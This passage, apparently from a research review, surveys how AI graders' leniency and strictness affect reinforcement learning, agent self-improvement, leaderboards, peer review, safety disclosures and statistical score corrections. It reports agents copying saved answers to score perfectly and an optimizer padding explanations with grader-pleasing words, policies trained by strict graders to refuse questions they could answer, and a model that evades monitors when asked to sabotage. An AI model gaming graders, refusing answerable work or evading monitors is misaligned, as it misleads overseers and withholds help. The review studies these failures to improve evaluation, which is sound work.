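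Leniency had a second cost, even with the penalty in place. Llama never learned to abstain, and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when Yue and Vance trained it with the answer key. A uniform bonus normally cancels in GRPO because every answer receives it. Here only answers receive it, while "I don't know" always earns 0.5. If q is the chance that an answer is right and f the false-accept rate, the expected reward for answering is f + J × q. Answering therefore pays when

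q > (0.5 − f) ÷ J.

For Qwen3.5-9B, f was 0.49 and J was 0.38, so any answer with more than about a 3% chance of being right was worth giving.

### How strict graders taught models to refuse

One way to reduce leniency is to make the grader stricter. Each AI grader reported a probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance raised the probability required to accept it. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA with Qwen3.5-9B as the grader. The third column is calculated from the published error rates using the formula above. True reward is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts and scaled to 100.

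| False accepts | False rejects | Chance of being right needed for answering to pay | Wrong answers per 100 | "I don't know" per 100 | True reward | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (standard setting) | 13% | 3% | 18 | 1 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 18% | 26% | 57% | 6 | 26 | 81.0 | 42% |
| 6% | 42% | 85% | 2 | 48 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 2% | 56% | Never pays on average | Under 1 | 61 | 69.0 | 98% |

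With the answer key as the grader, the true reward was 83.7 and Llama refused 2% of the capitals.

In the strictest setting, the grader accepted only 44% of correct answers, so even an answer certain to be correct received a lower average reward than "I don't know." Answering had the higher average reward only on the kinds of questions where the grader accepted correct answers more often, and the policy learned to recognize those questions. Nobody could have predicted this harm from J, which was slightly higher in the strictest setting (0.42) than in the most lenient one (0.38).

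Moderate strictness helped the weaker policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which gave more wrong answers for the grader to reject. Its true reward was 65.5 with the lenient grader, about 70 when the grader accepted half of the policy's answers, and 66.9 in the strictest setting.

The last column of the table covers countries that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia and the Roman Empire. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of them, and it named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts. After training with the strictest grader, it answered "I don't know" to nearly all of these questions but still named the capitals of present-day countries. The grader gave the answers it rejected a fairly high probability of being right. For the Roman Republic, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance, but the threshold was 98%.

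Twelve training questions caused most of the loss. They asked for the capitals of former states, and Llama knew the answers. Yue and Vance copied the rejections of the moderately strict grader in the table's second row, then changed only the verdicts on these twelve answers. On new questions about former states whose capitals it knew, Llama refused 5% when the grader had accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it had rejected them all. In both cases, Llama said "I don't know" to under a tenth of ordinary test questions. With a copy of a stricter grader, refusals rose from 31% to 97%, and rejecting only four of the twelve answers raised them to 85%.

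Part of the damage comes from strictness itself. When a grader rejected correct answers at random until the policy abstained as often as in the strictest setting, Llama still refused about half of the questions on capitals. At moderate strictness, it lost only 4–5% of them to random rejections. Two of the four AI graders caused losses of 38% and 42% at that level, and the other two caused losses of 3% and 7%.

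Llama was also stricter than its grader. In the strictest setting, it declined to name 62–95% of the capitals of former states that its own grader would have accepted. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know," it gave the right capital for 95% of those it had refused, so it had retained most of the answers.

A developer who monitored only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have missed the problem. Policies trained with strict AI graders withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. With the AI graders, the policies withheld different answers but about the same number. Counting rejections separately for each kind of question before training would have revealed the risk.

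A panel of graders made the same kind of error. A majority vote of five graders, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training with this panel, Qwen refused to name 85% of the capitals it could name before training, and Llama refused to name 95%. When one grader rejected a correct answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. A less strict panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve training answers, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

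Even an answer key can be too strict. On one set of questions, simple text matching against the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. These models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, down from 26% before training.

A better-informed grader kept the policy from losing the category but taught it little about which individual answers were right. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions, whether the reward came from the answer key or from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yue and Vance came within 0.2 points of the answer key on average without any outside grader, by sampling 32 answers from the untrained model and rewarding the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Policies trained this way refused only 9–11%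 of the capitals. The method did 3.4 points worse in the one case where the model was badly overconfident, so a developer still needs some labeled questions to set the threshold.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Arunkumar and colleagues, who found lenient graders more harmful than strict ones for the same amount of misranking, but the policy in that study could not abstain. Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers, so it is unclear whether strict graders would teach similar refusals in longer writing. When they tried one other task, the graders' rejections did not cluster in categories.

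### One wrong answer shared by many problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether an error spreads further when the grader accepts the same wrong answer to many problems. They had a network with about 100,000 parameters multiply pairs of single-digit numbers, a task small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each of the 64 problems, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer that the researchers chose. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the grader always accepted the same number of errors.

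Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong on average. The table gives the averages over ten runs after training.

| Wrong answer accepted on | Accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One problem each | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more likely on others. Each time the grader rejects the answer, the effect is the opposite. An error that the grader accepts on only a few problems therefore tends to disappear. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether problems shared a wrong answer.

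Whether the shared error grows depends on details of training such as the step size. At the step size in the table, the ten runs ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong, and the median was slightly below the starting level. With steps three times as large, that share rose in all ten runs, by 60 points on average, while errors accepted on a single problem still declined. With even larger steps, those errors increased too.

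Li and colleagues also compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a grader. One removed a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. The policy was 8 points more accurate after the first repair than after the second, or 38 points with the larger steps. The grader's reward was above 0.97 after either repair, so it would not have shown this difference.

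This mechanism could explain why wrong answers to factual questions did not spread to other questions, while a stock phrase that the grader accepts everywhere can come to dominate a model's answers. It fits the faulty programming tests less well, because their errors neither grew nor disappeared. Li and colleagues planted the errors themselves in a very small model, so they present the mechanism as a hypothesis for large ones.

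### Accurate graders and useful rewards

A more accurate grader does not always train a better policy, partly because accurate verdicts can leave many answers with the same reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions. One version of the grader marked each criterion true or false, and another rated it from 0 to 10. A stronger AI grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the final policies.

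Ratings produced a better policy than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 with GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two training graders. Yet that grader's ratings matched the reference labels less closely than its verdicts did. This accuracy comparison is imperfect because a rating loses a little credit for each point it differs from the label, while a verdict is either right or wrong.

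Ratings probably help because they produce fewer ties. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of answer pairs in a group that received identical rewards. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied. GRPO can't train a model to favor one tied answer over another. Ratings reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, grader and subject.

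Leniency can create ties. When the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B, marked all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time, it accepted more unmet criteria. In one case, ties rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of groups in which every answer earned the same reward rose from 3% to 34%. But the resulting policy scored only 1 to 2 points lower out of 100, so the remaining groups still provided a useful signal.

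A more permissive grader can produce a better policy. In one study, asking graders for the verdict before the explanation made them accept more of both the met and the unmet criteria, but it gave the best average score in 12 of 16 settings. Many of the study's differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and AI models supplied all the reference labels.

Other work also finds that a grader's accuracy is only loosely related to its usefulness in training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a mathematics grader that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Large differences in accuracy do matter. In another study the paper cites, graders that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

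### Which errors spread

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, explains much of the disagreement by separating three kinds of error:

- **Random errors** mostly slow learning. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B was less tolerant and collapsed at 30%.
- **Errors tied to certain inputs, which the policy cannot trigger,** lower accuracy gradually or do little harm. The faulty programming tests belong here. So do answer keys containing a model's own mistakes, which cost 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.
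- **Errors that the policy can trigger** can stop learning or destroy performance. When a grader accepted every answer containing the word "python," true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly," accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

The results of Yue and Vance complicate the second category, because rejecting a few answers about former states did spread to new questions. They measured how much of an error's effect on training questions carried over:

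| Grader's error | Effect carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen without a pattern | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other graders reject | 9% |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the graders accept | 26% |
| A strict grader's own false rejections | 17–27% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting most correct answers to certain kinds of questions | 77–87% |

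Errors spread most when they depended on something the policy could recognize, either in the question or in the form of its own answer. This is probably also why exploitation grew in Scale AI's rubric experiment, since on almost any question a policy can mention the right topic without making the required point.

The categories are better established for Qwen models and smaller models than for others. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

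The review also found that AI graders tend to be too lenient. On one mathematics benchmark, an AI grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Rubric graders also mostly err toward acceptance. Exceptions include AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

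Measuring a grader's error rates once before training may not be enough, because a policy's answers change as it learns. Nearly all the error rates in the review come from fixed sets of answers. According to the review, graders accept more wrong answers from stronger models, but researchers had not directly measured this effect during reinforcement learning. Zhou's self-play experiment comes close to measuring it, since the model accepted a larger share of its own wrong answers after training than before.

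## Observations of graders in use: agent development, leaderboards and peer review

AI graders influence which instructions a company gives its agents, which model leads a leaderboard and how conferences review papers. Reports from these settings describe both leniency and strictness, sometimes in the same system. Hardly any of them document what harm resulted when a grader wrongly passed an output. Peer review comes closest to providing this evidence, because conferences record both scores and final decisions.

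### Agents that improve themselves against a grader

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI systems that rewrite their own instructions. In one setup, an agent reviewed contracts, the system scored its work, and an AI optimizer edited the agent's instructions, keeping edits that didn't lower the score. In a related one, the optimizer edited the instructions of a grader that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Wahi used ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each and sorted eleven kinds of failure by whether the scoring error came from the grader's judgment, the surrounding software, the reference answers, or the optimizer exploiting such flaws.

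The code grader was sometimes very lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 to a user-interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, so its memory use kept growing. A human expert gave the component 2. Another program failed to release memory inside a busy loop, which would eventually crash it, yet the grader gave it 4 for robustness where the expert gave it 1. In a third case, the grader described code that silently discarded every error as defensive, so it had noticed the flaw but misjudged it.

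A contract grader made the opposite mistake. One clause contained a stray semicolon and a forbidden three-year term with automatic renewal. The agent flagged the term, but the grader failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, the agent and a human reviewer rejected the same clause for different valid reasons, and the grader failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

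The surrounding software caused another failure. The optimizer replaced the code grader's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the grader stopped returning usable scores and the software gave everything a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because 3 was closer to the human average than the grader's usual 4s and 5s. The system adopted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

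Wrong reference answers did more direct damage. Because of a software bug, the reference answers listed some faulty contracts as acceptable. An agent therefore lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

The optimizer also learned to fill the agent's explanations with vocabulary that a grader scored highly. This raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Some agents with file access found saved answers and copied them, scoring 47 out of 47 on a suite where the same agent scored 68.1% without that access. A faulty test case exposed the copying, because the agent could pass it only by reporting an ordinary period as a serious violation, which an honest review would not do.

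Wahi added five layers of fixed checks:

1. Agents take the tests in a clean environment without tools or saved results.
2. The models that diagnose failures and propose edits have no tools and see only what the system gives them.
3. A program rejects edits that are too large, break the output format or tell the agent to read files, even if an AI reviewer approves them.
4. Larger suites keep some cases hidden from the optimizer.
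5. Suites include an impossible case, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds of editing. Six were edits that the AI reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total somewhat overstates what the checks achieved, because it includes the empty rubric, which a person caught, and two edits that added more examples than the program allowed, although the optimizer's own instructions permitted them.

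The check behind those six reversals compares pass rates before and after an edit, but in some suites an AI grader decides which cases pass. An edit that exploits the grader's leniency raises the pass rate, so the check would keep it. Wahi lists leniency as only partly addressed and both kinds of strictness as unsolved.

Tightening the code grader's rubric did not help. After four rounds of changes, the grader's exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the grader to write its explanation before the score raised agreement to 51.9%, but that is only three more matches than at the start, out of 54 code directories, and each figure comes from a single run. Senior engineers had provided the reference scores for only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match them had provided the rest.

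### Human drafts near the bottom of a leaderboard

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) compared experts with an AI grader as judges of literature reviews. The experts, 105 people with experience of writing AI papers, compared pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew. About 3,000 of these judgments produced chess-style ratings for human drafts and nine AI systems. Human drafts came first on overall usefulness with 1,669 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 1,449. When the AI grader, Qwen3-235B, judged a sample of 500 comparisons, GPT-5.2 came first with 2,490 and human drafts came eighth with 310.

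The ratings make the disagreement look broader than it was. They spread far apart when a judge's choices are very consistent, so the order matters more than the size of the gaps. Qwen3 ranked the nine AI systems almost as the experts did, with two neighboring pairs swapped. The published ratings give a rank correlation of 0.97 for those nine systems and 0.64 with the human drafts included, though Zhao and colleagues report 0.47 for the full list. A developer choosing between AI systems would have learned nearly the right order, but someone asking whether AI had overtaken human writers would have reached the wrong conclusion.

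A second AI grader might not have revealed the problem. Qwen3 agreed with DeepSeek-V3.2 on about 75% of comparisons but with the experts on only 61%, counting ties as half. Zhao and colleagues suspect the graders mistake fluent, model-like writing for quality, which would fit the preference for AI-written discharge summaries in the German hospital study. When the researchers gave Qwen3 similar comparisons that experts had already judged, along with research suggestions from human drafts, its rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

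AI graders don't always prefer AI writing. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected.

### The right order with the wrong distances

For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 tasks based on decisions that European executives face. Six models answered the tasks, and two experts scored each answer on a five-point rubric and a task-specific checklist. DeepSeek V4-Pro then graded the same answers.

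| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, grader | Checklist, experts | Checklist, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The grader put the models in the same order as the experts. Its rankings of the answers to a task also matched individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings matched one another (Kendall correlations of 0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.34 to 0.43). Its average offset on the rubric was almost zero, but it overrated the best model by 0.40 points and underrated the worst by 0.32, the opposite of central tendency. On the checklist, it was stricter than the experts with all six models, by 6.5 percentage points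 on average.

The experts' own scoring may explain part of the difference on the rubric. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the tasks, and 92% of these met the benchmark's standard for a solved task, compared with 57% of Fable 5's answers to the full set. Yet the expert answers averaged 4.33 on the rubric, not far above Fable 5's 4.14. If the experts gave similar rubric scores to answers that differed in quality, the grader's wider spread of scores may be partly right.

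The way Arnal and colleagues selected tasks may also have made the grader look strict on the checklist. The authors had to rewrite each task until another AI grader credited a test answer with at most 60% of the checklist items. This favors tasks on which AI graders are strict, because different graders often share errors.

### AI-assisted peer review

Reviewers who use AI give slightly higher scores on average. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarizes an early analysis by Russo Latona and colleagues, who found AI assistance in at least 15.8% of reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%.

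Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a larger difference at the 2024 and 2025 conferences, using word frequencies to detect AI-assisted reviews. On nearly 11,000 papers that received reviews both with and without AI assistance, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were about 0.25 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points for weak papers and close to zero for good ones. They used one human review to sort each paper by quality and the other reviews to compare scores, so this pattern did not come from selecting papers by their low scores.

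People who use AI to review papers seem to restrain its leniency. When GPT-4o reviewed papers on its own, it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, and it scored papers written without AI assistance about 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. But when Sharma and colleagues gave it the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept, it accepted only 19.1%, whereas the conference had accepted 46.5%.

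Area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend decisions, also use AI. At the same review scores, papers whose chairs' summaries showed AI assistance had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. Chairs may be more willing to let AI write the summary when they have already decided to accept, so AI may not have changed the decisions.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that classify about 21% of 75,800 reviews at the 2026 conference as AI-written. The study compares human and AI scores on 8,015 papers that had both. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap may exist partly because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

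Baumann and colleagues also had AI reviewers score 60 of the papers. Reviewers based on GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and those based on Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. When a model rewrote a paper after reading its AI review, the AI scores rose by another 0.45 points. However, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that the gap between AI and human ratings varies with the model and the research area, and that some models are stricter than people in areas such as theory and optimization.

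Higher scores don't necessarily lead to more acceptances, because a conference with limited space can raise its threshold. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the best evidence on acceptances, a randomized trial at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The trial drew on 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to let reviewers make limited use of AI. The organizers moved a random tenth of those papers to a policy that banned it.

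| Policy | Papers accepted | Average score (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI use allowed | 26.5% | 3.32 |
| AI use banned | 27.0% | 3.31 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the trial tested a policy, not AI grading, since even the permissive policy allowed reviewers to use AI only to understand papers and polish their writing. Compliance was also poor. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using it in forbidden ways.

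A text classifier rated 59% of a sample of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy. Because AI use differed by only about 22 percentage points between the policies, its effect on an individual review could be four or five times the effect of the policy. If so, the trial can't rule out that AI use raises a review's score by about 0.2 points. Sharma and colleagues found a difference of a quarter of a point on a longer scale, which is within that range.

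Another large conference, AAAI-26, provided one clearly labeled AI review for each of 22,977 papers. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and research suggestions. These preferences can't show whether the reviews were lenient.

### What laboratories disclose about their safety graders

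OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Several of their 2026 disclosures mention automated safety assessments, but none of the disclosures described here gives a false-accept or false-reject rate for a safety grader.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment tests that come before internal use. These tests act as a release gate, so if an AI grader scores them, its false-accept rate matters. In the section on whether responses follow safety policy, OpenAI warns that graders change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The section gives no error rates for the graders.

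The same card reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. A monitor that missed more misbehavior would also raise fewer flags, so the lower count is good evidence of better behavior only if the monitor's detection rate stayed about the same.

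OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card describes a pre-release check in which the company had the new model rewrite the last reply in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, then labeled the results automatically.

Leniency can be the cautious choice in tests of dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's rule that refusals count as successes in such tests. The rule may overstate what the model can do, but it keeps evaluators from missing a dangerous skill because the model refused to show it.

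Anthropic bases its release judgments on more than automated grades. When it announced Claude Mythos 5, it cited an automated assessment that found little misaligned behavior. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. It also cited outside testing by the research group METR to support its separate judgment that the risk from automated AI research was low.

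People have checked automated results in a few cases. Anthropic had its policy experts read the conversations behind Claude Opus 4.7's scores on longer safety tests and describe the model's strengths and weaknesses. WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card Findings* repeats Anthropic's figure that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings on 89% of 198 software vulnerability reports, and to within one level on 98%. These figures don't show whether the remaining ratings were too high or too low, and they concern software flaws rather than a model's own behavior.

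An update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also counts wrong passes on a test of web research. An improved check for cheating found nine more solutions that used unintended shortcuts. Anthropic marked these wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. On a version of the test that used several agents, the check found 11 more cases, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

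## Tests of statistical corrections to reported scores

A developer can keep a lenient grader and correct its scores. Experts label a calibration set of outputs, the developer measures how far the grader's verdicts differ from theirs, and a formula turns the grader's pass rate into an estimate of the true share of good outputs. These corrections remove most of the effect of leniency on an average score when the labeled outputs come from the model being scored. With a poor grader, the corrected score is often no more precise than an estimate from the experts' labels alone. A correction calibrated on another model's outputs can make a comparison worse than no correction would.

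### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues, the source of the error rates in the worked examples, tested both voting rules and a statistical correction. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and each model then graded all the feedback, including its own. Experts labeled about 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models. Depending on the model, 86.5% to 95.4% of the feedback was valid.

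Most of the graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%). Because so little feedback was invalid, leniency could add only a few points to most scores. The largest error by a single grader was an underestimate of 17.6 points. That grader passed 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, when 92.8% was valid.

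A majority vote of the 14 graders did little better, and its largest error was 14.8 points. Much of this error came from missing verdicts. In 9.7% of cases a grader misquoted the feedback or broke the required format, and the missing verdict in effect became a vote for "invalid." Jain and colleagues recovered many of these verdicts by approximate text matching, which cut the largest error to 4.8 points. Even so, the majority rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

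A "minority veto" rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 graders call it invalid. Its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. Jain and colleagues used the expert labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto also needs a calibration set.

The veto would make a poor release gate. It accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback passed all 14 graders, so no voting rule could have rejected it. The scores were accurate because the errors nearly canceled. When 7.5% of feedback is invalid, the average here, wrong acceptances add about 5.2 points to the score and wrong rejections subtract about 4.2. If only 60% of a model's feedback were valid, the veto would overstate its score by about 25 points.

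The regression estimates every model's true score and every grader's error rates together. For each pair of model and grader, it assumes that

share accepted = g × t + (1 − g) × f,

where g is the model's true share of valid feedback, and t and f are the shares of valid and invalid feedback that the grader accepts. The 14 models and 14 graders give 196 acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns. That looks like plenty of data, but worse models with more lenient graders would produce the same acceptance rates as better models with stricter graders. Without any labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore penalized estimates that departed from the experts' labels, with the most weight on how often each grader rejects invalid feedback.

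With labels for one model, the regression matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. Comparing that figure with the veto's 2.8 points slightly favors the regression, because 1.2 is the average error over six tests, each on the one unlabeled model, while 2.8 is the largest of six errors. Giving each model the average score of the other five, without using any graders, would have been off by 2.3 points on average, because five of the six models scored almost the same. Still, with four or more models labeled, even the regression's worst result beat the best vote. Labeling five of the six models took about 200 person-hours.

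### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When a developer already has estimates of t and f, the same equation gives the true score directly. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this solution in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to AI graders. Since J = t − f, the share of outputs that the grader accepts, a, can be written as

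a = f + J × g,

and solving for g gives

g = (a − f) ÷ J.

In the first worked example, the lenient grader reports 87.6% for the weaker model. With f = 0.75 and J = 0.21, the corrected score is (0.876 − 0.75) ÷ 0.21 = 0.60, which matches the model's true score of 60%.

When J is small, a small calibration error can change the corrected score substantially. Suppose the grader rejects 25% of bad outputs and the true score is 60%. If the calibration set gives an estimated rejection rate of 30%, the corrected score becomes (0.876 − 0.70) ÷ 0.26, or 67.7%. If the estimate is 20%, the score becomes 47.5%. Each point of true quality changes this grader's pass rate by only 0.21 points, so the formula magnifies differences almost fivefold, including those caused by error. With a grader that rejects 90% of bad outputs, mistaking that rate for 95% would raise the corrected score only from 60% to 62.2%.

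The uncertainty of the corrected score has three sources: the graded outputs, the labeled bad outputs and the labeled good ones. For n graded outputs and a calibration set with m<sub>0</sub> bad and m<sub>1</sub> good outputs, its variance is approximately

[a(1 − a) ÷ n + (1 − g)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m<sub>0</sub> + g² × t(1 − t) ÷ m<sub>1</sub>] ÷ J².

With 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labeled ones, the lenient grader's corrected score of 60% has a 95% interval of about ±23 points. The 200 labels alone would give an interval of ±6.8 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the grader.

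Lee and colleagues calculated when the corrected score beats the labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of graded outputs. If half the outputs are good and the grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones, J must be above about 0.71, which means the grader classifies over 85% of each kind correctly. If 90% of outputs are good, J must be above about 0.86. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

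They also give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's total width below 10 points, but it is unusually favorable. The grader passes 30% of all outputs and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected score is zero and the interval's lower half is cut off there. If half the outputs were good, reaching that width with the same grader, which accepts 90% of good outputs, would take about 640 labels. Estimating the score from experts' labels alone would take about 385.

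### Prediction-powered inference

Another method skips the error rates and measures the grader's average error directly. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the grader scores all the outputs and experts label a random sample of them. The estimate is

grader's average on all outputs − (grader's average − experts' average on the labeled sample).

Suppose the lenient grader passes 87.6% of all outputs. On a sample of 200 labeled outputs, it passes 174 (87%) and the experts pass 118 (59%). The grader's pass rate on the sample is 28 points too high, and subtracting 28 points from 87.6% gives an estimate of 59.6% for all outputs. The formula doesn't divide by J, so a poor grader can't push the estimate to an extreme value.

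PPI can still be less precise than the labels alone, because it adds the grader's noise to the experts'. A refinement called PPI++ controls this with a weight λ (lambda):

experts' average on the labeled sample + λ × (grader's average on the unlabeled outputs − grader's average on the labeled ones).

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even with a biased grader. PPI++ chooses the weight that minimizes the variance, and the worse the grader, the closer that weight is to zero.

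The table compares the methods on the worked example, in which 60% of outputs are good. Its figures come from applying the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to an assumed set of 1,000 graded outputs and a separate random sample of 200 labeled ones. The second grader accepts 96% of good outputs, as the first does, but only 10% of bad ones.

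| Method | 95% interval, lenient grader (J = 0.21) | 95% interval, better grader (J = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±23 points | ±5.3 points |
| PPI | ±7.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.5 points | ±4.2 points |

With PPI++, 200 expert labels give as precise an estimate as about 218 labels would alone if the grader is the lenient one, and about 530 if it is the better one. However many outputs are graded, PPI++ can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Correlation is a poor test for leniency, but it is the right measure of a grader's usefulness here because the labels correct the offset. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a grader only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the maximum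 gain is about two-thirds. The lenient grader in the table has a ρ² of about 0.1.

### Bias, precision and labels in practice

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which experts labeled 20, 100 or 200. The uncorrected scores were biased in most settings, and their intervals usually missed the true value. All the corrections greatly reduced the bias, although Rogan–Gladen remained noticeably biased with 20 labels. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect.

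They then estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two AI graders judged all 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair, and the methods could use a random tenth of the human votes. The average widths of the 90% intervals were as follows:

| Method | Total width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |

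An interval 76 points wide gives almost no information about a win rate. PPI++ did far better, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with the human votes alone. The standard formula gives an interval about 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes, so the graders, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added no precision.

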